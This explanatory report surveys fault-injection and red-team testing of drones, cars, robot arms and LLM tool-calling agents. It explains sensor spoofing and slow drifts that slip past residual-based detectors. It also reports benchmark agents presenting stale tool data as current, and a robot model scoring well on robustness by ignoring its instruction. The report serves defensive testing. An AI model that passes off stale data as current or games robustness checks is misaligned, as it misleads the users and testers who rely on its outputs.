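*Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, by Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022), added random errors to the depth camera readings of a simulated drone that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Without errors, the drone took 124 seconds and always arrived. Errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre affected energy use more than the success rate. The success rate fell only to 95 percent, but energy use rose by 29 percent because the noise made obstacles look bigger and the drone kept replanning its route. At 2 metres, the flight took 262 seconds and the success rate fell to 82 percent.

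They also flipped single bits while the drone's processor was building its map, planning a path or controlling the flight. Flips in the map had the least effect. A map consists of many small cells, so the correct ones can make up for a corrupted one, whereas a planned path or a motor command has no such redundancy. But when Rubaiyat and colleagues corrupted the lane positions that openpilot's vision stage passed on, 539 of 540 activated faults led to a hazard. In perception, an error in one of many raw values does much less harm than an error in the few numbers passed to the next stage.

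Wan and colleagues estimated that running a small drone's computing on two redundant units to protect against faults would make its mission 1.27 times as long, and using three would make it 1.89 times as long, because of the extra weight and heat.

A fault can also enter above the level of sensors and motors. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects faults as high-level commands that are safe in the short run but spoil the mission later. A safe lane change that takes the car past its last possible exit would be an example.

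### Why nobody tests every fault

Suppose a team wants to test 10 signals with 5 types of fault each, and a run has 6,000 time steps at which the fault could begin. That is

$$10 \times 5 \times 6{,}000 = 300{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

At ten minutes a run, the campaign takes 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years. A hundred simulators in parallel would finish in three weeks, but the campaign covers only one driving scenario, one severity and one duration for each fault. The team might also have to repeat it after any software update.

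Sampling faults at random reduces the number of tests, but most runs are wasted because the faults do no harm. A driving computer recalculates its commands many times a second, so a brief error often disappears before the wheels respond. Filters also smooth out sudden jumps, and the car usually has enough empty road around it to absorb a mistake.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a tool called DriveFI that predicts which faults will be dangerous before simulating them. It relies on a safety margin:

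$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe as long as $\delta$ is positive. DriveFI looks for the set of critical faults, meaning those that would turn a safe moment into an unsafe one:

$$F_{\text{crit}} = \{\, f : \delta > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \hat{\delta}_{\text{do}(f)} \leq 0 \,\}$$

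The hat marks a prediction, and $\text{do}(f)$ means that the tool forces one variable to its faulty value and computes the effects.

DriveFI makes the prediction with a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities. The links follow the layout of the driving software, from the objects the car perceives to the throttle, brake and steering. The researchers trained the network on golden runs and on runs with random faults. For each moment of a new golden run, DriveFI predicts the speed and heading the car would have one step after each fault, then calculates the new stopping distance. It simulates only the faults predicted to eliminate the margin.

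In one DriveFI example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second (75 mph) when another driver cuts in, reducing its safety margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The margin becomes negative, and even full braking can't prevent a crash. With the original 20-metre margin, the car would have had much more room to correct the same fault.

The team tried the method on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in three simulated city scenarios. Each scenario had 41 fault types and 2,400 moments, giving 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would take 615 days. DriveFI identified 561 critical faults across the three scenarios in under four hours. Simulating these took another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82 percent) caused a hazard, mostly a collision with a pedestrian. The researchers report a 3,690-fold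 speed-up, which counts only the four hours of prediction. Including the 54 hours of simulation, the speed-up is more than 250-fold.

For comparison, they report that 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. However, the two campaigns did not sample the same faults. The three scenarios had 295,200 possible faults, of which at least 460, or about one in 640, were dangerous. If the 5,000 injections had been drawn at random from that list, about eight should have caused hazards. But 2,400 of the random runs flipped bits in the graphics processor of a different system, Nvidia's DriveAV, on simulated freeways. The result is good evidence that random bit flips seldom matter, but it can't reliably show how much guidance helps.

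To check for dangerous faults that DriveFI missed, a team could simulate 1,000 randomly chosen faults that DriveFI's network had dismissed, which would take about six days. If none caused a hazard, the team could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of the dismissed faults were dangerous. That could still be nearly 900 faults, more than the 460 that DriveFI found. Guided search is therefore a good way to find dangerous faults, but it provides only weak evidence that few remain.

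### What newer campaigns can reach

By 2026 researchers could inject faults into the neural network that interprets openpilot's camera images, a component that Rubaiyat and colleagues had to replace. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits at a time in the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Such a network has over 53 billion possible pairs of bits, too many to test exhaustively.

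Their method first ranks the weights by how strongly each affects the predicted path and keeps the top 100. It then tries flipping individual bits in those weights, keeps the one that pushes the path furthest in a chosen direction, such as acceleration or a left turn, and repeats the process for the second bit. During the drive, rules much like those of the 2018 study decide when to switch to the corrupted network. Zhao and colleagues tested four scenarios and five types of fault with 20 repeats each, which makes 400 runs of 60 simulated seconds. Because they varied the choice of bits and the choice of moment separately, their results show how much each contributes:

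| Bits | Moment | Too close to car ahead | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Guided | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Guided | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Guided | Guided | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of which bits to flip accounted for nearly all of the difference in results. Timing may matter somewhat more than the table suggests, because the "random" moments all fell between seconds 20 and 40, when the car was already fast and close to the one ahead. The first row shows why golden runs are necessary. The car left its lane in 1 percent of runs without any fault, so random bit flips did not make it leave its lane more often.

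Most runs used an older version of openpilot, 0.8.9. In a smaller test on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network, guided flips still caused forward collisions in 27.5 percent of runs.

None of these percentages measures the chance that a stray cosmic ray will crash a car. The rows with random bits, which are near zero, come closer. The fault model is also open to dispute. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory can repair only one flipped bit in each stored word. But it can detect two, so a car that responded to the warning could reload the network or hand over to the driver. If the two flips fell in different words, the memory would repair both. Jha and colleagues assumed in 2019 that memory had this protection and left memory faults out of DriveFI. Which assumption is right depends on the car's computer.

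Researchers also test for drone failures that occur when no part is broken. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that runs on top of PX4. The testing tool, SaFUZZ, sends an ordinary command, such as a pilot's request to take over, at an awkward moment, sometimes adding wind, compass interference or noisy satellite positions. It ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours on one desktop computer. Of the 11 failures it reported, 8 were real and 3 came from mistakes in the rules that judged the tests. The developers had found only one of the eight in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights.

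One of these failures depended on when the pilot asked for control. The drone ignored every request made within the first second of takeoff and 65 percent of those made between 1 and 5 seconds. It ignored none after 5 seconds, so a test that always sent the request at second 6 would have missed the failure. The team had not known that the software accepted the command only after moving from its initial flight mode to the next.

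Language models now write some of the tests too. In *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), a model is given a normal driving scenario and a description of a fault, and it writes a program that runs the two together. Without special training, 68 percent of its programs compiled, and 81 percent of those ran properly. After training on 600 corrected examples, 96 percent compiled, and 93 percent of those ran properly. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that this cuts the time to prepare a fault type from 12 hours to 10 minutes. They estimate that the total time for a campaign with 20 fault types and 1,000 runs would fall less sharply, from 440 hours to 203, because the runs take as long as before.

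The generated tests ranked driving tasks by difficulty in the same order as the handmade ones, but the scores differed. When the camera lost 10 percent of its frames, the car completed 55 percent of overtaking manoeuvres in the handmade tests and 62 percent in the generated ones. For following another car, the figures were 94 and 92 percent. Generated tests therefore seem good enough for finding weak spots but less suitable for estimating how often a car will fail. As with Wan and colleagues' drones, bit flips in this car did the least damage in perception and the most in control.

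### Simulator, test bench or real vehicle

Road testing alone can't settle whether a self-driving car is safe. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a car matches human drivers' fatality rate. Engineers therefore do most fault injection in simulation and only some of it in more realistic settings.

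| | Simulation | Hardware in the loop | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | The driving or flight software | The software and the computer it runs on | The whole vehicle and its surroundings |
| Cost | Low; many runs in parallel | Moderate; each run occupies a rig | High; needs a vehicle, a site and staff |
| Danger | None | Very little | Real |
| Typical blind spot | Timing and physics | Physics and surroundings | Faults too dangerous or too hard to produce |

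Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the vehicle's actual computer to a simulated world. Yuan and Kurdahi used such a rig because a pure simulation can miss hardware effects, such as a steering command that comes late when the processor is busy. They report that the hardware costs under $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car before insurance, maintenance and safety staff. Each run takes about 12 minutes, including setup. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is an intermediate option in which a real car drives among virtual traffic.

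Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish between false confidence, when a simulator is easier than the real world and hides a failure, and false alarms, when a failure appears only in the simulator. Chambers and colleagues found false alarms when they repeated six of their eight simulated failures with a real six-rotor drone. Four occurred again. The other two involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, and in the real flights the drone correctly obeyed the pilot. The team concluded that the simulator modelled geofences badly. These flights could reveal only false alarms. To find false confidence, the team would also have had to fly tests that the drone had passed in simulation.

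The real flights were also risky. In one, the drone kept switching between landing and flying to an old target position, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The team did not test the remaining two failures in real flights because one required control over satellite signals and the other involved landing in a mode that could have wrecked the aircraft. Live testing is the most realistic method, but it tends to leave out some of the most important faults.

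A sensible campaign searches widely in simulation, moves the cases that depend on timing to a hardware rig, and then flies or drives a small selection, including some cases the system passed. It helps to check what each stage has confirmed, because a simulated car with photorealistic camera images may still brake at a different point than it would on a real road. Only 61 of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data and how the vehicle then behaved.

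### Faults that nobody imagined

Engineers can list only the faults they have thought of, and they have probably designed for these already. A fault-injection campaign could therefore produce thousands of reassuring results without testing the faults they overlooked.

Testers can use field records to choose which faults to inject. Rubaiyat and colleagues concentrated on sensor and perception faults because these accounted for about 44 percent of disengagements in records from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A disengagement occurs when a self-driving car under test returns to human control. For drones, *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes a study of 569 real bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, the two large open-source autopilots. Zhao and colleagues justified injecting double bit flips partly by citing earlier research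 on memory faults in working computers.

Injecting effects instead of causes also helps. A tester could have reproduced the danger to the two MK30s, without knowing whether rain played a part, by making the distance sensor report during the approach a height that fits an aircraft on the ground. There are many more reasons for a wrong height than ways for it to be wrong, so the same injected fault covers rain, dust, a faulty update and deliberate spoofing. Bulusu classes spoofing as an adversarial fault with the same effect of corrupting a value.

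Both replies have limits. Field records describe earlier machines, and a new design may have removed the part that kept an old fault harmless, as Amazon did with the landing switches. The records also contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Chambers and colleagues deal with part of this by turning every surprise, in simulation or in flight, into a new set of tests, but they can only do so after the surprise has happened.

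Combinations of faults are even harder to test. Bulusu warns that systems pass laboratory tests and then fail in the field when several deviations coincide, such as a machine that no longer matches its model and a message that arrives late. Each of these might be on the list and do no harm alone. The 300,000 single faults in the earlier example form about 45 billion pairs, and no one can simulate more than a tiny fraction of them.

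## Testing against deliberate attacks

An attacker needs to find only one pair of faults that works, without testing all 45 billion. They can take their time searching for it on another copy of the same machine.

Suppose a dangerous combination of conditions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising on each flight. An operator with 100 flights a day can expect it about once every three months. An attacker who can create those conditions will produce them on the first attempt and at the worst moment, such as just before landing. Redundancy also offers less protection against attacks than against independent faults, because one attack, like one faulty update, can affect every copy at once.

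Engineers can estimate the rate of random faults from service records, but they cannot estimate the rate of attacks this way. How often attacks occur depends on who wants to attack and what they know, and the rate can rise suddenly from zero when someone finds a new method. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), in discussing how much secure software is worth, argues that the safety industry has some idea of what random, independent failures cost, but that the cost of a flaw is much harder to measure when "an intelligent and informed adversary" is looking for it.

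Attackers also adapt. Bagchi and colleagues point out that many defences for machine-learning models assume a known attack strategy and guarantee little or nothing if the attacker changes it even slightly. A test with a fixed list of attacks therefore shows only how well the defence handles those attacks.

### Origin, layer and effect

Bulusu classifies every disturbance along three axes:

| Axis | Possible values |
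|---|---|
| Origin | Unintentional, adversarial, or control-semantic (the controller's model no longer matches the machine) |
| Layer | Physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware, network |
| Effect | Wrong values, wrong timing, model mismatch |

This gives 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 combinations. The false height readings that brought down the two MK30s fit best under unintentional origin, sensors and wrong values. If somebody had caused them on purpose, only the origin would change.

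Three well-known attacks illustrate the scheme. In satellite spoofing, a transmitter imitates navigation satellites so that the receiver computes a false position, and a drone may drift away or land in the wrong place. In an acoustic attack such as RockDrone, sound makes the gyroscope register rotation that isn't happening. In lidar spoofing, false laser returns make nonexistent obstacles appear or hide real ones.

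All three attacks belong to the same combination (adversarial, sensors, wrong values). None requires breaking into the software, and all can look like ordinary interference. But a tester would treat them differently. False rotation rates go straight into the loop that keeps the drone level, so the defence has very little time to respond, whereas a false position can build up over minutes. False lidar readings may cause an unnecessary stop by inventing an obstacle, or prevent a necessary one by hiding a real obstacle.

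The scheme is more useful for finding gaps in research. Bulusu finds that this combination is the most studied, while few researchers have looked at attacks on the physical process itself, such as changing a machine's load. Some of the classifications are debatable. Bulusu lists HACMS, a US military programme to keep hackers out of vehicles, under control-semantic faults rather than adversarial ones.

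### Measuring a defence

To test a defence against false sensor data, engineers start the attack at a known time and measure how long the system takes to detect it, how far the system has drifted by then, and whether it regains control. As with the chemical reactor's stuck sensors, the measurements have to come from a source that the attack cannot reach. Bulusu cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor data and replayed them to the operators while it drove the machines to destructive speeds.

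The choice of attack matters a great deal. Take a simplified estimator that tracks only position and moves its estimate a fraction $K$ of the way towards each satellite reading. If the false position moves away by $d$ metres per reading, the residual $r$ (the gap between the reading and the prediction) follows

$$r_{i+1} = (1-K)\,r_i + d$$

and levels off at $d/K$. Let $K$ be 0.1, with five readings a second and an alarm threshold of 2 metres. A sudden jump of 30 metres sets off the alarm at once. A drift of 0.1 metres per reading produces a residual that never exceeds 1 metre. After a minute the false position is 30 metres off, the estimate has followed it to about 29, and there has been no alarm. A test that used only the jump would have given this detector a perfect score.

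Real estimators also use motion sensors, which makes the calculation harder but does not remove the problem. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives conditions under which false satellite signals still pass the statistical checks in a drone's own monitor. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in detectors that rely on residuals, which respond well to abrupt changes but miss a slow drift until it has grown large. Reporting the largest drift that a defence misses is therefore more informative than reporting its average detection time over a few convenient attacks.

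Drones that fly in a group can check their positions against each other, but this fails if false satellite signals shift all of them by the same amount, because the distances between them still look right. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tests a defence in which some drones, called anchors, have an independent position reference and help to correct the rest. In 20 simulated runs with eight drones, their satellite-based positions drifted by 10.1 metres, while the error after correction was 0.39 metres. When all the anchors drifted in the same direction as the attack, a simple version of the defence detected only 12 percent of attacks, while a version first calibrated on data from before the attack detected 97 percent.

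The 0.39 metres is an error in estimated position. It shows that the drones could locate themselves again, which they must do to regain control, but a full test would also check whether they returned to their course without hitting anything. Other tests leave out the first stage, detecting the attack. For example, the eight RobResilience attack scenarios were designed so that the robot detected every attack.

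### The HACMS red team

Some of the best-documented attacks on autonomous vehicles took place in the 2010s under the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself. A red team (professional hackers who attack a system with its owner's permission) then tried to break in. Its members came from the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

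The rules gave the attackers the design documents and the source code, and Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they also sat in on design meetings.

| Stage | What the red team could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Six weeks with full documentation | Took over the quadcopter in flight and broke into the helicopter within an hour |
| After phase 1 | Six weeks of wireless attacks on the quadcopter | No break-in |
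| After phase 2 | Six weeks, plus administrator rights in the part of the computer running the camera software | Destroyed the camera software but could not get any further |
| After phase 3 | Attacks from outside and from less critical parts on board | No exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt software |

The researchers relied on formal verification, in which engineers write down exactly what a program should do and prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. The central component was seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs in separate partitions. It has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing it took two person-years and proving it correct took 11 more. For the quadcopter, the researchers also proved that it would ignore any message that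 was malformed or lacked valid credentials.

Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes an April 2017 demonstration that also showed recovery from an attack. Attackers who had broken into the quadcopter's camera partition overloaded it, which crashed the camera software and cut off their access. The quadcopter kept flying, and the operator restarted the partition within seconds over the secure link.

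The best-known test was a helicopter flight with people on board. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes a team so confident that it was "willing to risk the lives of those two pilots" while the red team attacked the helicopter in flight. According to the less dramatic final report by Rockwell Collins, which led the work, the helicopter flew on 9 February 2017 with a safety pilot who could override the computers, and it faced two attacks planned in advance. The red team had built an infected maintenance device, and Boeing had altered the camera software to lure the helicopter out of its permitted area. Both attacks failed against the new software. The flight was a good demonstration, but the six-week assessments are better evidence because they let the attackers choose their own methods.

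### What the proofs left out

HACMS excluded attacks that required physical access and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) describe two more limits in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. Nobody can stop an attacker from jamming a radio link, so they could only specify what the aircraft should do when the link fails. The aircraft will also obey an attacker who takes over an authorised operator's identity.

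Much of the software was also unverified. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system, which the builders accepted because the computer running seL4 shielded it from the outside world. Drivers, the programs that operate individual devices, caused more delay than anything else. One made the quadcopter's software fail under heavy load, and the team found the cause only two weeks before a demonstration. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further gaps, including about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines that run at start-up.

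The accounts also differ on what the researchers had proved. Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved the quadcopter memory-safe, meaning that its programs cannot read or overwrite memory they shouldn't. That claim depends largely on Ivory, a programming language designed to rule out such errors. But according to Rockwell Collins' report, a formal proof that Ivory produces memory-safe code was "work-in-progress".

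None of this work would have stopped the three sensor attacks, which leave the software intact. The helicopter project included a function that decides whether the aircraft is on the ground, and Rockwell Collins warned that a wrong answer in the air could destroy the aircraft. In simulation, the team's high-assurance version withstood an attack that caused an arithmetic error. But even a correct version of the function would, like the MK30's landing software, give the wrong answer if its inputs were false.

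### Hacking cars in a week

Security events for vehicles are often closer to a training camp than a test. The CyberAuto Challenge, founded in 2012, brought students from 14 US universities to Dearborn, Michigan, from 20 to 24 July 2026. Carmakers supply modern cars and engineers who know them, and the event's 2023 call for students lists eight or nine students per car as the ideal team size.

Toyota's *How the CyberAuto Challenge Is Developing the Next Generation of Cybersecurity Talent* describes a schedule of three days of classes, a 24-hour assessment of the car, and a final day of presentations. The classes cover the car's internal networks, wireless links and the recovery of digital evidence. In one of the event's smaller contests, a student broke into a simulated charging station, the first win in that contest in seven years, according to the University of Southern Maine's *USM Students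 Conquer the CyberAuto Challenge*.

During the assessment, teams divide up the car by interest. In *Cyberauto Challenge 2025*, the participant lzydry describes working in a hardware group that extracted firmware and ended up presenting a method for testing car components. Most students had given up by about 2 a.m.

The carmakers hear the findings, but participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders learn little about how secure the cars are. If a team finds nothing after three days of lessons and one long night, that is only weak evidence that the cars are secure. Toyota openly uses the event to recruit.

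Other events emphasize results more. *Global Vehicle Cybersecurity Competition (VCC) Open* (2025) reports that entrants in the Vehicle Cybersecurity Competition both attack and defend, and that the 2025 winners' prize included a trip to Pwn2Own Automotive in Tokyo in January 2026. Pwn2Own contestants try to find previously unknown vulnerabilities, so every success there identifies a real weakness.

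### What a failed attack proves

DARPA says the rebuilt helicopter "has yet to be successfully hacked" and argues that a mathematical proof of what software does "implies someone cannot hack it". Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's narrower final verdict that the vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack".

When a red team fails to break a system, the test shows only that this team did not succeed with the time and access it had. If 1,000 randomly chosen faults cause no hazard, a tester can calculate an upper limit on the share of faults that are dangerous. A red team's attempts are not a random sample of future attacks, so their failure gives no such limit. But a single successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable. In 2015, two researchers remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

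The HACMS results are still strong evidence that the new software was much harder to attack. The red team broke into the original helicopter in an hour, so its later failures were not simply due to a lack of skill. It had six weeks to break into the new software, with the source code and a foothold on board, and did not succeed. A different group of hackers, at the DEF CON convention, also failed to break into the quadcopter, though they had much less time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* called the software "unhackable", but neither test can establish that.

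Testers could learn more from a failed attack by planting known weaknesses in the system beforehand. If the red team finds eight out of ten, it has roughly a one in five chance of missing a similar unknown flaw. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

A proof can cover some of those, because it applies to every input, including ones that no attacker has tried yet. Experience with CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, suggests that the remaining problems are likely to be in unverified code and in the model of the hardware. Fisher and colleagues recount how a researcher's random tests found 325 bugs in various compilers, and the ones in CompCert were in those two places. Six years of computing time turned up no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

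A red team facing verified software should therefore spend most of its time on the proof's assumptions about components such as drivers, hardware and sensors. HACMS ruled some of these out of scope, which was reasonable for a research programme but would be a serious omission in a test of a vehicle about to enter service. Software updates are another reason to combine proofs with red-team tests. Engineers can rerun a machine-checked proof after an update to find the steps that no longer hold, whereas repeating the red-team test would take another six weeks.

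## Testing robots and software agents run by large AI models

The HACMS researchers could prove properties of their software because engineers had divided it into parts and written down what each part should do. Many newer robots and software agents rely on one large learned model for most of the work, which leaves fewer places to inject a fault or install a check.

In openpilot, the vision stage passes lane positions to the controller. Testers can corrupt those positions before they reach the controller, as Rubaiyat and colleagues did, and engineers can add a check that rejects sudden sideways jumps. Contests that use corrupted driving images can score this kind of perception stage by itself. A single model that turns images into motor commands usually produces no intermediate lane position or object list. Testers can still corrupt its inputs, outputs or weights, but they can't easily tell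 whether a bad command came from misreading the scene or from poor planning.

Errors are also harder to recognise. Most large models don't predict the next sensor reading, so there is no residual to trigger an alarm. If a robot's camera is blacked out, the model still outputs movement commands in the usual format. A language model that receives a wrong price can still write a fluent, confident answer.

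### Changing the scene around a robot arm

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs the next small movement of a robot's arm and gripper. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single arm, is a standard test of these models.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO while changing seven conditions, one at a time. The table gives success rates for two of the models and the mean of all ten.

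| Condition changed | How | Mean of ten | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.6% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera view | Outside camera moved or turned | 28.5% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose | Arm begins with different joint angles | 30.5% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise | Blur and similar distortions | 50.8% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or target moved | 60.9% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
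| Lighting | Colour, direction, shadows | 61.0% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Instruction | Longer or indirect wording | 65.3% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | Different wall and table textures | 67.5% | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Changes to the camera view and the robot's starting pose hurt performance most. Some changes were large, such as moving the camera up to twice its normal distance away, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 16.8 percent of cases when the outside camera moved.

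The mild effect of rewording the instructions is misleading. When the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. A model can therefore get a good robustness score by ignoring the input that the tester changed.

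Training on altered scenes helped, but unevenly. After further training on more than 20,000 demonstrations with the same kinds of changes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT raised its overall success rate from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but with a different starting pose it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. Pairs of changes also reduced success more than expected from their separate effects.

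Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 96.75 percent on LIBERO and 80.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus without any training on the altered scenes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports a model that describes movements relative to the current scene rather than in fixed coordinates. It scored 66.0 percent with a changed starting pose, compared with 46.2 percent for the best of the earlier models.

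### Faults in the robot itself

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed eleven properties of the hardware and its setup, such as the camera mounts, the control rate and wear on the gripper pads. Across eight models, the success rate fell from 93.2 percent to 76.7 percent at the third of five severity levels and 50.9 percent at the highest.

With a twisted camera, the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus scenes scored 86.7 percent, against 70.1 percent for the ordinary version. Training on altered images didn't help when the calibration between camera and arm was wrong (66.3 against 67.3 percent), because this fault makes every movement go off at an angle but leaves the camera images looking normal.

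The effect of a fault also depends on where it enters the system. Cui and colleagues added noise to the arm position reported to the models and found no effect on success, apparently because the models locate the arm by sight. When they added the same kind of noise to the controller's own estimate, an error of 2 centimetres cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 96 to 47 percent. They tested one fault at a time, all in simulation. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) adds locked and stiff joints, which earlier benchmarks left out. With these faults, the arm can fail to carry out a command even when the command is correct.

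A fault can look normal at first, as when a robot's camera image freezes. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen camera images with black ones. When the wrist camera froze, the robot's movement commands pointed in almost exactly the normal direction for the first second, but between about 2.5 and 4 seconds their direction was almost unrelated to the normal one.

| Wrist camera fault from the start, model π0.5 | Black image | Frozen image |
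|---|---|---|
| Task success | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved another object by more than 2 cm | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Sustained contact force above 100 newtons | 0% | 36.0% |

Success rates alone would not show most of this difference. In ten trials per fault on a real arm, the robot failed every time with either wrist-camera fault. When the outside camera's image was black, it succeeded nine times, but in two of those trials it touched something it shouldn't have. Engineers can check the images before the model receives them. Images from a working camera always contain some noise, so a small program could detect a freeze by looking for identical frames.

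### Breaking an agent's tools

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as programs that search for flights, change records or charge cards. Testers place another program between the agent and its tools. This program passes most calls through but interferes with some replies. The usual faults are timeouts, malformed or incomplete replies, partial outages in which some tools stop working, and stale data, such as last week's fare presented as today's.

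*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected such faults into 20 tasks, including travel booking, and counted how often agents recovered. A simple design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a more elaborate one that also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The samples are small, and the models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) are old.

Stale data is harder to handle than a timeout because nothing signals an error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a normal run and replays it with only one tool reply changed. One test asked for India's current population and replaced the tool's answer with the 2011 census figure, still labeled with its year. Three of five agents presented it as current. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts and error messages from as low as 30 percent to 100 percent. With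 stale data, its success rate stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 because a retry doesn't update the data.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a reply as a problem in 91.3 percent of cases when it contained an explicit error, and in 58.8 percent when it contained a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 percent of cases with no injected fault, so some of the correct detections were probably luck. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference. Not every miss is the agent's fault, because, as *SSCBench* (2026) points out, an agent may never receive information that contradicts the false value.

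Measuring recovery requires a fault-free baseline, like the golden runs used in driving tests. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the records in the same state as in its own fault-free run. Even without faults, two runs ended in the same state in only 63.3 percent of cases. Only one fault, a missing tool, clearly reduced recovery below that baseline, to 39.9 percent.

Results also depend heavily on how long the fault lasts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, injected faults with a probability of 20 percent, and most models kept nearly all their accuracy. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on public reports of tool problems, and the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger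 a share of its score than one with 20 billion. About 91 percent of the faults in this mix were permanent, so retrying the same tool was mostly useless. The drop therefore partly measures how much any agent can do with broken tools. Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test, because people are more likely to report faults that persist.

### The payment that timed out

Gupta's simulated timeouts returned an error without running the tool, so a retry was always safe. They could not test cases where the tool runs but its reply is lost. For example, an agent booking a flight might receive a timeout from the payment tool after the card has been charged, and retrying could charge it again.

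Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three situations that can look identical to the agent. The payment may never have happened, it may have gone through, or it may still be in progress. The traveller's total bill depends on what the agent does next:

| Agent's response | Never happened | Went through | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry blindly | $600 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
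| Give up | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Look for the charge, retry if absent | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Retry with the original key | $600 | $600 | $600 |

The key in the last row is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended payment. The payment service processes the payment for each key at most once and returns the original result for any repeated request.

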